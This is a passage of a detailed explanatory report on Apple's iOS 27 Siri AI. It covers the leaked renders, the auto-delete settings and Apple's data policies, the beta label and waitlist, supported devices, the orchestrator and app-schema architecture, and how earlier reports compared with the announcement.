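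Apple was only testing both buttons in March, and Gurman did not mention either by name in his long article of 28 May. He gave more detail on the Camera app, which would get a Siri mode alongside photo and video. A user could take a picture and send it to an outside AI service or look for similar images on Google. The mode would replace Visual Intelligence, Apple's existing tool for identifying what is in the camera's view. Gurman thought its more prominent place in the Camera app might get people used to visual AI before Apple released smart glasses and AirPods with cameras.

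### How Bloomberg made its pictures

Until late May, most of this had been described only in writing. Eleven days before WWDC, Bloomberg published its own illustrations of the new design, which iDrop News credited to Gurman's team in *Siri’s New Island Home*. Bloomberg wrote in *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) that it had based them on "information viewed by Bloomberg" and on accounts from people with knowledge of Apple's plans.

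The pictures showed a conversation in the Siri app, the app's page of past chats and the "Search or Ask" screen. Another picture showed Siri in the Photos app and as a search option, according to Cult of Mac.

Many people saw these pictures under headlines that called them leaked. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Siri App and 'Search or Ask' Feature* (2026) had "Leaked Images" in its headline, though its text correctly called them renders and "re-created screenshots". Tom's Guide's *Leaked iOS 27 screenshot renders give us our first look* said further down that Bloomberg had worked from internal descriptions. Bloomberg's own phrase, "information viewed", is broader and could mean documents, photographs or the software itself. Bloomberg did not specify which.

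Bloomberg's pictures of the app were illustrations. The illustrator had to fill in whatever the sources did not supply, and nobody outside Bloomberg could tell which parts those were. The pictures are therefore decent evidence that the app had a grid of past chats and a search bar at the top of the screen, but weaker evidence for spacing, fonts or colours, which an unaltered screenshot would show exactly. Bloomberg may have redrawn the screens to protect whoever showed them to its reporters, since a real screenshot can contain clues to whose phone it came from.

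Bloomberg made the renderings of the Siri app itself, so they may not match Apple's design in details such as colour. MacRumors wrote that the app had a dark interface by default, as earlier rumours had suggested, and the renderings seemed to support this. But Gurman had written in March that the app would have light and dark versions and follow the phone's setting, so Bloomberg may have drawn only the dark one. Another MacRumors reader complained about the renderings, "This doesn't look like anything Apple would make."

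Gurman also warned that Apple often tests several designs and could show a different one in June. Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* quoted his warning in full.

### One reporter's sources, and what they left out

Sites such as MacRumors, iClarified, iDrop News and Engadget summarised Gurman's reporting on the design without finding sources of their own, so the number of articles made it look better confirmed than it was. His accounts from March and May agree on the main points, but both may have relied on the same sources.

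The only public evidence from Apple was the glowing "26" in its WWDC artwork, which Gurman thought hinted at the new Siri's glowing cursor. This was weak evidence, since a glow in a conference logo could mean many things. But his reports were specific enough for anyone to check on 8 June, which gave him a good reason to be careful. He was right about the basic gesture, as Apple announced that people could swipe down from the Dynamic Island to start a conversation.

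Gurman called Siri an "always-on agent" but did not say whether it would keep working in the background or just be available from any screen. He also did not say whether Siri would ask for permission before sending a message or changing an appointment. It was also unclear where Siri would appear on devices without a Dynamic Island. MacRumors expected the new Siri to work on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, and one of its readers asked about the iPhone 16e, which has no Dynamic Island. The iPad and Mac, which were also getting the app, don't have one either.

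The largest gap in Bloomberg's reporting was how well the new Siri worked. In February, Gurman had reported that Siri gave wrong answers, responded slowly and failed to process some requests. In his articles of 24 March and 28 May, he gave no error rates or response times and did not say whether Apple had fixed those faults. He did write in March that employees were testing the personal-data and onscreen features in iOS 27, and that many people working on them thought most would not be ready until the autumn.

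## Auto-deleting chats and Apple's privacy argument

Gurman reported in his newsletter of 17 May 2026 that the Siri app would let users choose whether to keep conversations for 30 days, one year or forever. Apple's Messages app already had the same three options for texts, according to 9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026).

In an app that keeps every conversation, a question about a rash or a debt could still be there years later.

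Gurman also expected Apple to limit Siri's memory, meaning what it carries over from one conversation to the next. Memory is separate from chat history, so a chatbot can delete the conversation in which a user mentioned being vegetarian and still use that fact when suggesting dinner. MacRumors quotes Gurman as writing that there would be restrictions on "what information can persist and how long it can be retained", but he gave no figures.

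Apple planned to make privacy "a centerpiece" of its WWDC presentation, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s Revamped Siri Will Support Auto-Deleting Chats*. Gurman thought Apple would contrast Siri with rivals that train their models on people's conversations and store chat histories in the cloud. Thurrott added that Apple might point to Siri's lack of ads, since ChatGPT had begun showing them to some users in the United States.

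Google's involvement made this plan awkward because its main business is advertising, which depends on knowing about its users. Gurman expected Apple to say little about Google's role in the new Siri. The concern was mostly about appearances, since Apple's agreement with Google reportedly barred the use of Siri chats to train Gemini.

### The settings in iOS 27

When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June, it called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant" and said the app would sync conversations privately through iCloud. Apple left the deletion timer out of the press release, but beta users found it in Settings under Siri > Keep Conversations.

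The three options, 30 Days, 1 Year and Forever, were the ones Gurman had reported. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* found that Forever was the default in the developer beta. If the user chooses 30 Days or 1 Year, the phone deletes any conversation older than that. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* listed the same options in the public beta. Apple does not describe the timer in its iOS 27 settings guide or its Siri privacy policy, so these beta tests are the best evidence of how it works.

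Some sites had expected a stricter default. Thurrott thought Apple might delete chats automatically unless users chose otherwise. The Next Web wrote in *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* that, in Apple's view, people should not have to opt in to such protections, but in the beta they did have to. Many people never open a settings page, so their chats will stay in the app until they delete them.

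Users can also delete chats by hand. In July, *Siri App* (Intriago, 2026) warned that the app did not ask for confirmation and had no folder for recently deleted chats. That is good for someone who wants a chat gone, but an accidental tap could delete a useful one. Turning on the 30-day timer after a year of use would probably remove about eleven months of chats in the same way.

The app does not save everything. Engadget found that it left out some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song.

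By default, iCloud copies the chat history to the user's other Apple devices. Apple promises end-to-end encryption for this in its policy *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026. The user's device encrypts each conversation before sending it, and only that user's devices have the keys to decrypt it, so Apple's servers pass the data along without being able to read it.

Tom's Guide had raised concerns about a detailed map of people's habits "sitting in the cloud". End-to-end encryption addresses most of that concern with respect to Apple itself. But syncing also puts the conversations on more devices, so a chat started on a locked iPhone may appear on a Mac the whole family uses.

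Apple does not specify in its Siri policy whether iCloud Backup, which is on by default, includes Siri chats. The end-to-end encryption it promises there applies to syncing.

### What Apple keeps after a chat is gone

Deleting a conversation removes it from the Siri app. Apple's policy describes several other records, and nothing in it links them to the Keep Conversations setting:

- **Search queries.** When Siri needs information from the web, or the user asks for something like an album, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve its products. Users can turn this off with a setting called Help Apple Improve Search.
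- **Request data.** Apple records what type of request somebody made, whether it worked, details of the device and, if the user allows Siri to use location, roughly where the device was. It may keep this for up to two years.
- **A history on the device.** The phone keeps transcripts of Siri and Dictation requests and may use them to personalise Siri. Apple's instructions for deleting them involve turning Siri off.

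If a user asks Siri about a rash, the timer deletes the conversation a month later, including whatever the user said about their symptoms. But if Siri searched the web for an answer, Apple may still have the query.

Apple does not associate this data with the user's Apple Account. It stores the request data under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so an employee should not be able to look up one person's requests. The same design probably also stops Apple from finding and deleting a particular person's old queries. It gives less protection when the query itself contains a name or an address.

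If a user agrees to help improve Siri, Apple can also store audio, transcripts, Siri's replies and the conversation history from the app. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, the company may keep this material for up to two years, or longer for the small share that reviewers have checked. Apple then also stores searches made through Siri, even if the user has turned off Help Apple Improve Search.

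Different rules apply to requests that Siri passes to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT extension is off until the user enables it. After that, iOS 27 may show a confirmation prompt before sending a request, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, though users can turn the prompt off.

How OpenAI handles a request sent to ChatGPT depends on whether the user has linked a ChatGPT account. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, forbids OpenAI to train models on requests from people without a linked account, or to store those requests unless the law requires it. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, written for iOS 18, makes the same commitment. But if the user continues the conversation in ChatGPT's own app or website, OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies.

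If the user has linked a ChatGPT account, the conversation is saved in their ChatGPT history, and OpenAI may use it for training if the account's settings allow. Siri's auto-delete timer doesn't delete that copy. A person who set Siri to delete chats after 30 days but linked a ChatGPT account two years ago could have two years of these requests stored at OpenAI.

### How the other chatbots compare

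Siri's shortest setting keeps chats for less time than Gemini's. Google's chatbot can delete a user's activity after 3, 18 or 36 months, according to the technology site Stuff. ChatGPT and Gemini also offer temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history and are not used for personalisation or training. Meta introduced a similar feature in May 2026, shortly before Gurman's newsletter.

| Service | How long it keeps chats | What stays out of the history | Use of chats to improve models |
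|---|---|---|---|
| Siri app | Forever by default; 30 days or one year if the user chooses | Some short commands | Full conversations if the user opts in; search queries unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT | Saved in the account's history | Temporary chats | Users can turn this off |
| Gemini | Users can set deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months | Temporary chats | Temporary chats excluded |
| Claude | Saved, but users can delete individual chats | Incognito chats | If the user allows it |

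In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude users' data for up to five years if they let it train on their chats.

People have to know that a subject is sensitive before they start a temporary chat. An auto-delete timer also covers conversations that nobody thought about at the time, but it leaves them all in the app for at least a month.

The comparison weakens one part of the argument that Gurman expected Apple to make, because Apple also uses people's data to improve its models. Its policy allows it to fine-tune Siri, Search and speech recognition with data about requests, and this normally applies to anyone who uses Siri. The differences are that Apple needs permission before it collects full conversations and does not store what it collects under the user's account. These protections are substantial and don't depend on the auto-delete timer.

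### Who could read an old conversation

The timer helps most against someone who can unlock the phone, such as a jealous partner or a thief who has seen the owner type the passcode. Encryption doesn't stop them, because the phone decrypts the chats for whoever unlocks it. After three years of steady use, the 30-day setting would leave about 3 per cent of the conversations on the phone, and the one-year setting about a third.

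Even then, the protection is uneven. If Siri answered the question about Mom's flight from an email, deleting the chat leaves the email in the inbox, where a snooper can read it or ask Siri about it. The timer is more useful for questions that exist nowhere else on the phone, such as the one about the rash. But it doesn't delete last week's conversations, which may be the ones a suspicious partner most wants to see.

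The timer adds little protection against Apple itself or a hacker who broke into its servers. Apple cannot read the synced history however long the user keeps it, and its policy is that Private Cloud Compute does not retain requests. Apple can read the search queries and request data, but the timer does not control those. Someone worried about this risk would do better to turn off Help Apple Improve Search and decline to share recordings.

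A legal demand could go to Apple, to OpenAI or to the user. Apple can hand over only data it can find and read, so a demand to Apple for someone's synced Siri chats should produce nothing readable, whether or not the chats are set to auto-delete.

OpenAI is in a weaker position because it stores linked users' conversations in their accounts, and a court can stop it from deleting them. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted, as potential evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but until September the order required it to keep new ones.

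If investigators have the phone and can lawfully unlock it, the timer limits what they find, just as it does with a thief. But in the United States, people who expect to be sued generally have to preserve relevant records, and leaving a 30-day timer running could get them into legal trouble.

### An option or a structural difference

The Next Web wrote that auto-deletion was meant to make Apple's approach look structurally different from that of competitors whose users must turn on a privacy mode. It called the feature clever positioning "regardless of whether the privacy argument is fully coherent".

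Before the announcement, Gadget Hacks' *iOS 27 Siri Auto-Delete Feature* objected that a setting people must turn on protects "the people least likely to need the reminder" and misses those who never look at their settings. The article also raised the question of whether deletion would cover Siri's memory, Apple's logs and anything already sent to an outside model, because a timer that covered only the visible transcript would be much narrower than it sounded.

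The default in the beta supports the first objection. A structural protection, such as end-to-end encryption, works even for people who have never heard of it. The timer is a useful option similar to one Gemini already had, but with a shorter minimum. Apple's claim would have been stronger if the default had been 30 days or one year, though many users would then have lost conversations they wanted.

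On the second objection, Apple's policy is fairly clear about Apple's logs and ChatGPT, which each have their own rules, but much less clear about memory. It says the history on the device "may be used to personalize your Siri experience", but does not explain what Siri retains from that history, for how long, or whether deleting a conversation also deletes the facts Siri took from it. Gurman's "tighter limits" may exist, but users cannot confirm them from this policy.

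### What a shorter memory costs

Reece (2026), in *The new Siri will offer auto-deleting transcripts*, called the feature a trade-off because a short history would make Siri slightly worse. Ben Lovejoy described what a user might lose in 9to5Mac's *Here's why I won't be switching on auto-deleting Siri chats*. He had taught Claude to be brief, avoid flattery and link to its sources, and Claude had also used details from his earlier questions in later answers. Lovejoy planned to keep his Siri chats, deleting only the occasional sensitive one by hand.

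The argument assumes that Siri learns from old conversations as Claude does, but Gurman's report of tighter limits gives some reason to doubt this. If Siri makes little use of old conversations, keeping them forever brings less benefit, and the main loss from deleting them is that the user can't reread an answer.

Siri also depends less on old chats because it can use personal context, such as the user's email. A chatbot without that access personalizes its answers mostly from what the user has typed into it, so it relies heavily on chat history. Siri can find the details of a mother's flight in the user's email even if the user never asked about her last trip, and a 30-day limit on chats doesn't delete those emails.

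Preferences are harder to replace, because emails are unlikely to show that a user wants short answers or rejected three hotels last spring over the stairs. If Siri learned a preference only from a conversation and loses it when that conversation is deleted, the user has to explain it again. The one-year setting would keep the hotel conversation for the following spring's holiday, while the 30-day setting would delete it long before then.

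## Why Siri carries a beta label again

Gurman's newsletter of 17 May reported that Apple had put a "beta" label on the rebuilt Siri in its internal versions of iOS 27. He saw a "strong chance" that the label would stay in June's developer beta and thought it might remain in the public release, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026). The label would matter more in the public release, because most iPhone owners expect the September version to be finished.

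On 5 June, three days before WWDC, Gurman said that Apple was also using the word "preview" internally. He thought the company might introduce "a waitlist of some sort", as it had for the first Apple Intelligence features in iOS 18.1 and iOS 18.2, according to iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27’s New Siri*.

He was right about both. Siri AI came out in September as a beta, and people had to join a waitlist to use it. Apple mostly dropped the waitlist in early November but kept the beta label.

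### The labels of 2011 and 2024

Apple kept the beta label on the original Siri for two years after its launch in October 2011, MacRumors noted in June.

The label came back in autumn 2024 with the first Apple Intelligence features. It is less clear when Apple dropped it from those features, but it had done so by autumn 2026 at the latest. An Apple support page for iOS 27 lists features from that period, such as notification summaries and custom emoji, with no beta mark, but lists the new assistant as "Siri AI (Beta)".

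Apple used the beta label on both of its earlier big AI releases for the iPhone, and kept it on Siri for a long time. If Siri AI follows the pattern of the original 2011 Siri, it could still be in beta in 2028.

### From the June waitlist to open access

At WWDC, Apple let developers try Siri AI immediately and promised a beta for all users later in the year. The German site Apfelpatient expected a final version to follow with the autumn updates, but iOS 27 came with the beta.

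According to iGeeksBlog, developers who installed the first test version had to join a waitlist for the new assistant. Tapping "Try New Siri" in Settings brought up a banner reading "Siri with Apple Intelligence (Beta)" and a button to join.

Waits varied a lot. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, one person got access after about 48 hours and another was still waiting after nine days. 9to5Mac found that many testers waited one to two weeks.

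Some Mac users skipped the Siri AI waitlist in the first beta of macOS 27 by typing a single command, which turned the feature on immediately. The command stopped working for many people in the second beta, and some who had used it went back on the waitlist. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Killed Siri AI Waitlist Workaround in macOS 27 Beta 2* (2026) suggested that Apple had moved the check from the Mac to its own servers. Apple did not comment. The workaround shows that at least some Macs on the waitlist could already run Siri AI and needed only Apple's permission.

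In August, MacRumors forum member pdfu found signs in the seventh betas that the waitlist would continue after the public release. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that the code would show each person an estimated wait, which Apple could adjust from its servers based on demand and capacity. People who already had Siri AI from the beta would not have to queue again.

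On release day, 14 September, AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) said that users would have to join a waitlist for the new Siri. Someone who installed iOS 27 that morning and asked when Mom's flight was landing would still have been using the old version.

Apple relaxed its waitlist rule in the first week of November. It had told users on its support page that turning on Siri AI would add them to a waitlist. It revised the page to say that the download would start automatically and that Apple would use the waitlist only "during time of high demand", according to MacRumors' *Siri AI* news page. AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) described a test on 6 November that gave instant access.

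The beta label remained after Apple largely ended the waiting list for Siri AI. On 9 November the Japanese site 男子ハック's *Siri AIの順番待ちリスト、原則廃止に。需要が集中したときのみ適用* (2026) reported that Siri AI was still a beta and that the button in Settings still read "Try Siri AI (Beta)". Apple had also extended the label to other products, announcing in October that older Apple TV boxes would get Siri AI "in beta". Siri AI probably still has the label in December, since Apple would have good reason to publicise its removal.

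### Phones that never got in

Some people passed the waitlist, or should have, and still did not get Siri AI. Their posts on Apple's developer forum help to show how Apple controlled access, because they failed at different points. An iPhone or iPad seems to need four things:

1. **Eligibility.** The device, language and region must all qualify. One tester in Canada saw no waitlist option on an iPad until they changed its region to the United States, according to *iPadOS 27 beta*.
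2. **Permission.** Apple approves the request, at once or after a wait.
3. **The models.** The device downloads the AI models that run on it. They take up to 14 GB on the newest iPhones and up to 8 GB on older ones.
4. **Activation.** The new Siri replaces the old one.

The most detailed report, *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, comes from a developer with an iPhone 15 Pro. The phone's logs showed that the system repeatedly checked whether it had access to the new Siri, and each time found neither access nor a pending request for it. The developer reset the phone's settings, switched networks and created a new Apple Account in the United States, but none of this helped.

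The old Siri worked normally when the region was set to Ukraine, where Siri AI was not available. With the new American account, the phone responded to "Hey Siri" and then hung, so the developer had neither the old assistant nor the new one.

Apple's support staff told the developer that the public release would fix the problem, but it did not. By 15 September, Apple Intelligence took up 6.78 GB on the phone, twice as much as during the beta and not far below Apple's 8 GB maximum for that model, so the download was probably complete or nearly complete. An iPad Pro using the same Apple Account had activated without trouble, which makes a block on the account unlikely. The developer concluded that the fault was in enrolment, the step in which the phone requests and receives access.

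That is one person's reading of the logs, but Apple's bug-reporting system had marked the developer's reports as similar to more than ten others. Other people described related failures. An iPhone 15 Pro Max owner saw the message "Adding support for Siri is in progress" through five betas, according to *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*. In *I need Siri ai*, an iPhone 17 Pro owner got past the waitlist and saw "Siri (Beta)" in Settings, but the old Siri kept answering.

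These reports show that joining the waitlist and waiting was not always enough, but they can't show how common the problem was, because people with working phones rarely post on support forums. At least one of these faults remained in the version Apple released to the public.

### Daily limits

Apple separately announced in June that some Apple Intelligence features would have daily limits because they depended on "powerful server models". Most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, would raise those limits. Apple's main example was image generation, according to MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026).

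By 9 September the list also included Siri AI itself. Apple said on a support page that users who reached a limit would have to wait before using that feature again, and that they would be able to pay for more access. It did not say how many requests were allowed or what more access would cost. The limits would depend on the feature, the complexity of the request and how busy the system was, among other things. A question about Mom's flight, which may need several calls to a large model, could therefore use up more of the limit than a simple question.

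Apple has been inconsistent about when the limits begin. On the September page, it wrote that it would introduce them "in the future" and that users would have "enhanced access" at first. But on its general page about Apple Intelligence in iOS 27, it wrote that Siri AI and other features "are subject to daily usage limits".

On 16 November, MacRumors reported that Apple was "starting to test" limits and paid upgrades in the iOS 27.3 beta, with a free daily allowance for every Apple device. That testing suggests that the September page was closer to what users experienced. Most people who used Siri AI in its first two months probably had no fixed daily allowance, though Apple had reserved the right to impose one.

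Under its usage terms, Apple can also change the limits at any time, slow or suspend access for anyone whose use it considers unreasonable, and remove any Apple Intelligence feature without notice. These terms apply whether or not the feature is a beta.

### Warning, legal protection or server load

Apple has not explained why Siri AI is a beta. The simplest explanation is that the label is accurate and Apple wanted to warn people. In February, Gurman reported slow responses, wrong answers and requests that Siri did not process properly. He also found that employees could turn on a "preview" of the personal-data features in test software, and thought Apple might be planning to warn customers that the first release was unreliable. The failed enrolments and the mistakes that reviewers found over the summer also support this explanation.

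The internal label also fits this explanation, since Apple called the software a beta before any customer could see it. But internal versions of iOS are drafts of what customers will see, so Apple may have meant the label for the public from the start.

A second possible explanation is that Apple wanted protection against another false advertising lawsuit. The timing is suggestive, since Apple signed the class action settlement on 5 May and Gurman reported the label twelve days later. Apple had also become more careful with its wording after the 2025 delay. MacRumors' *Apple Adds Disclosure About Delayed Siri Features to iPhone 16 Pages* (2025) reports that Apple added a note to those pages saying the missing features were "in development".

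This is still an inference. Gurman's reports did not cite the lawsuit as a reason for the label, and Apple had used the same label in 2011 and 2024, before the case existed. The 2024 label did not prevent the lawsuit, because buyers sued over features that were missing, not merely unfinished. The label would be more useful against a complaint that Siri AI works less well than the advertisements suggest. Apple could then answer that it had told people the software was unfinished. Its lawyers have probably noticed this, whether or not it was the reason for the label.

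There is good evidence for the third explanation, server load, but it concerns the waitlist, not the beta label. Code in the August betas tied waiting times to demand and capacity, and Apple now says it uses the waitlist only during periods of high demand. 9to5Mac thought Apple had used the waitlist during the beta to measure how much people used Siri AI and work out how many servers it would need. According to pdfu, the waitlist also spread out the downloads, which came to more than 10 GB on some devices.

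Server load does not explain the label nearly as well. Apple mostly stopped using the waitlist in November but kept the label. Its image generator, Image Playground, also runs on servers and has usage limits, yet Apple does not call it a beta. A button marked "Beta" may reduce demand a little by putting off some cautious people, but Apple has much more direct ways to reduce it.

The warning therefore best explains the label, and server load best explains the waitlist. Apple may also have kept the label for legal protection, but so far the only evidence for that is timing and motive.

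### Selling phones with a beta

Many iPhone owners object to Apple calling a feature unfinished after using it to sell phones. MacRumors' *Apple Continues Removing iOS 18 Siri Personal Context References After Delay* (2025) notes that Apple Intelligence was a main selling point of the iPhone 16, although none of it was available when the phone went on sale. People who bought that phone for the new Siri eventually got a beta version.

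Gmail is the usual counterexample. Another reader recalled that it was in beta for five years but "was useful and worked properly" during that time. Gmail was also free, whereas iPhone buyers pay the full price upfront and cannot get a partial refund if the software stays unreliable.

The objection is fair, but removing the label would not make Siri AI work better. Apple could have delayed the assistant further, which would have made the same customers wait again, or released it without a warning. A labelled beta seems the best of the three options for people who already owned the phone.

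The beta label is harder to defend for new buyers. Someone who sees "Try Siri AI (Beta)" in Settings has already paid for the phone, so the warning comes too late to affect the purchase. It would do more good in advertisements and shops, where people decide whether to buy.

The objection will be stronger if Apple introduces the paid upgrades while Siri still has the beta label, because Apple will then be charging people for extra use of software it describes as unfinished.

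## What Apple announced on 8 June, compared with the reports

Much of the Siri AI that Apple introduced at WWDC on 8 June 2026 was the upgrade it had promised in 2024, with personal context, onscreen awareness and actions across apps. Apple also added web answers, a separate app, a camera mode and new help with writing.

### What Siri AI can do

Personal context is still the main difference between Siri and an ordinary chatbot. Apple's examples were finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, and photos from a recent trip. The hotel example is much like the question about Mom's flight, which Apple did not repeat in its release.

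Apple's example of onscreen awareness was a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner, asks Siri what to bring and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Siri can also write an email from scratch, or edit and share a set of photos.

Siri can now also answer general questions, such as when the next solar eclipse is, and take follow-up questions. For current events, it uses Apple's World Knowledge Service. Federighi told journalists that Apple had been building the service for several years and had not based it on Google Search, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

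The Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices. Miller (2026) noted in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen* that iPhones had never come with a standalone Siri app before.

A new Siri mode in the Camera app lets users ask about whatever is in front of them. It can estimate the nutritional content of a meal or, in the United States, split a restaurant bill through Apple Cash. Users can reach the same tools by taking a screenshot on an iPad or pressing a keyboard shortcut on a Mac.

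The writing features went further than Gurman's March report, which described a button that would mostly make existing tools easier to find. Apple announced that Siri could also match the way a user normally writes to each person. If someone usually sends their manager short bullet points, Siri will draft the next email that way. It also proofreads automatically as people type, including in most other companies' apps.

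Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) argued that Apple was finally delivering its 2024 promise after rivals had "already moved on to agents". This is a little harsh, since Siri AI is itself a simple agent. But it can take only the actions that apps offer it, which causes most of its limits.

### Which devices can run it

Siri AI works on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max, and every iPhone 16 or later model. It also works on these devices:

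- iPads with an M1 chip or later, and the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip
- Macs with an M1 chip or later, and the MacBook Neo
- Apple Vision Pro
- Apple Watch Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, if a compatible iPhone is nearby

At first, the new Siri supported only English, and Apple did not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the European Union or on any device in China. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only* that it was still limited to newer hardware after the September release.

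A smaller group of devices can run Apple's larger on-device model. In June, these were the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, iPads with an M4 chip or later, Macs with an M3 chip or later, and the M5 version of Vision Pro. The iPads and Macs also need at least 12 GB of memory. The larger model gives Siri more expressive voices and, except on Vision Pro, more accurate dictation.

That list excludes the standard iPhone 17 and every phone in the class action settlement. People who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri can use Siri AI, but without those two improvements. Their phones may also send more requests to Apple's servers, because a smaller model can handle less. Apple has not published figures on this.

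### The orchestrator, the index and the toolbox

Apple named three pieces of software that connect Siri's language models to the user's data and apps.

For each request, the system orchestrator gathers what a model needs and chooses which model to use, based on the request's complexity and how much personal context it requires. Federighi called the orchestrator "key to the privacy architecture of our entire system".

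The Spotlight index is a searchable record of content from the user's apps. Apple also calls it a semantic index, because it can match the meaning of a request as well as its exact words. Such systems usually turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "films" can then find a message that mentions only a film's title.

The App Toolbox identifies which actions the installed apps can perform. If the user wants to save something, for example, it can find an app that can create a note.

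Apple wrote in its release that the index and toolbox "work entirely on device", but it did not promise that personal data would never leave the phone. If the phone finds a friend's message locally but needs a model on Apple's servers to interpret it, it has to send at least the relevant text. Apple allowed for this in the same release when it promised that Private Cloud Compute would not store personal data from users' requests.

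### Finding a restaurant and saving it in a note

Suppose a user says, "Find the restaurant Sam recommended and save it in a note." Apple presented finding a recommendation and adding something to Notes as separate examples. But MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* reported that Siri could handle several tasks in one request, so it should be able to do both. The process would probably go like this:

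1. **Speech becomes text.** This comes first in Apple's own explanation to journalists, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026).
2. **The orchestrator writes a prompt and chooses a model.** The prompt is the text that the model works from. The model may be on the phone or on a server, and Apple has not documented which one would get this request.
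3. **Siri searches the Spotlight index for Sam's message.** Sam may have written "you have to try the noodle place on Fifth" without using the word "restaurant", so searching by meaning helps. Apple has documented the search but not exactly when it happens. The orchestrator might search before it calls the model, or the model might ask for the search.
4. **The model picks out the restaurant's name.** Apple has not documented this step, but Siri has to do something like it to know what to save.
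5. **The App Toolbox finds the action for creating a note.** Apple has documented what the toolbox does in general, but not how it chooses between Notes and another note-taking app.
6. **Siri decides whether to ask for confirmation.** Apple has documented the general rule. For a private note, Siri would probably go ahead without asking.
7. **Notes creates the note.** In Apple's design, the app carries out the action and returns the result to the system.

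Mistakes in finding the message or picking out the name would be hard to notice. If Sam recommended two restaurants and Siri saved the wrong one, the note would look normal. Apple has told developers that Siri may ask the user to choose between contacts with similar names, but it is not clear whether Siri would also ask the user to choose between two restaurants.

In a developer session on advanced features, Apple (2026) explained when Siri can ask for confirmation, which Gurman's reports had left open. Siri can ask before an action that could have serious effects, such as cancelling a calendar event. It may skip the question when a user edits a personal event but ask if other people are invited.

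Whether Siri checks before changing content that other people can see depends partly on the app. Siri treats content as private unless the app marks it as shared or public, so it may not check if the developer forgets to do that.

### What app developers have to do

Other companies' apps need extra code to work fully with Siri AI. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* demonstrates this with UnicornChat, a sample messaging app.

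The developer first describes the app's content as entities. In UnicornChat, each contact, conversation and message is an entity. The developer then fits each entity to an app schema, Apple's template for a common type of content. The message schema, for example, defines a message for Siri as having an author and some text.

Next, the developer adds the entities to the Spotlight index. A user can then ask for "the messages with Flare about movies" (Flare is one of the unicorns), and Siri can find them even if the messages only mention film titles. Apps with too much content to index, or content that changes too quickly, can run their own search on the user's words instead, but Siri then can't search that content by meaning.

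Actions need schemas as well. Apple groups the schemas into domains such as mail, photos and messages, and the developer connects each one to code in the app. Some schemas depend on others. When the engineer gave UnicornChat an action for sending messages but not one for drafting them, the app failed to build in Apple's programming tool. Siri needs the drafting action in case it has to show the user a message before sending it.

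Onscreen awareness works in a limited way without the developer's help, because Siri can read the text on the screen. But Siri can't respond to a request like "Play the third one" in a list of songs unless the app has labelled the songs as entities.

For content to move between apps, the developer also has to make it available in a form other apps can use. The apps never control each other directly. In a question-and-answer session, Apple (2026) explained that all such requests go through the orchestrator, for privacy and safety.

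Many developers objected to the schemas because Apple decides which ones exist. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah (2026) asked how an app could let Siri add tags to contacts when no schema seemed to cover that. Another developer in the thread pointed to Apple's own sample hiking app. The app's trails did not fit any of Apple's domains, so a hiker could not ask Siri to compare routes.

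Someone who had followed Apple's Q&A summarised the rule in the same thread by saying that Siri can find content without a schema but can only take actions that have one. Apple's published answers suggest a slightly looser rule, in which labelling content on the screen can also let users act on it when no schema fits, but Apple doesn't explain the limits of this.

Apple defended fixed schemas as a way to keep Siri predictable, safe and private across apps. This argument is reasonable for messages or payments, where a wrong guess can do real harm, but weaker for a hiking app, where comparing two trails changes nothing. With fixed schemas, Siri AI will work best with Apple's own apps and common types of app, such as messaging, and less well with unusual ones.

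One developer suggested a way around the restriction but had not tested it. An app could include its own AI agent and present it to Siri as someone the user can message. Siri would then message the agent, which would do the work.

### How the reports held up

The table compares the main reports with Apple's announcement and, where Apple gave no details, with the summer betas. "Unverifiable" means that neither the announcement nor the betas show whether the report was correct.

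| Item | What the reports described | What Apple announced or testers found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Siri | Siri AI, though the app is still called Siri | Changed |
| App | A separate Siri app on iPhone, iPad and Mac | The same, plus Apple Watch and Vision Pro | Confirmed |
| Dynamic Island | Siri and its answers appear there | MacRumors found both in the first developer beta | Confirmed |
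| Swipe gesture | Swipe down from the top centre to search or ask | Swipe down from the Dynamic Island to start a conversation | Confirmed |
| Opening screen | Users choose between past chats and a new chat | Apple did not mention this setting | Unverifiable |
| File uploads | Photos, PDFs and other files | Miller found photo and file uploads in the public beta | Confirmed |
| Chat sync | The app saves past chats | The app also syncs them through iCloud | Changed |
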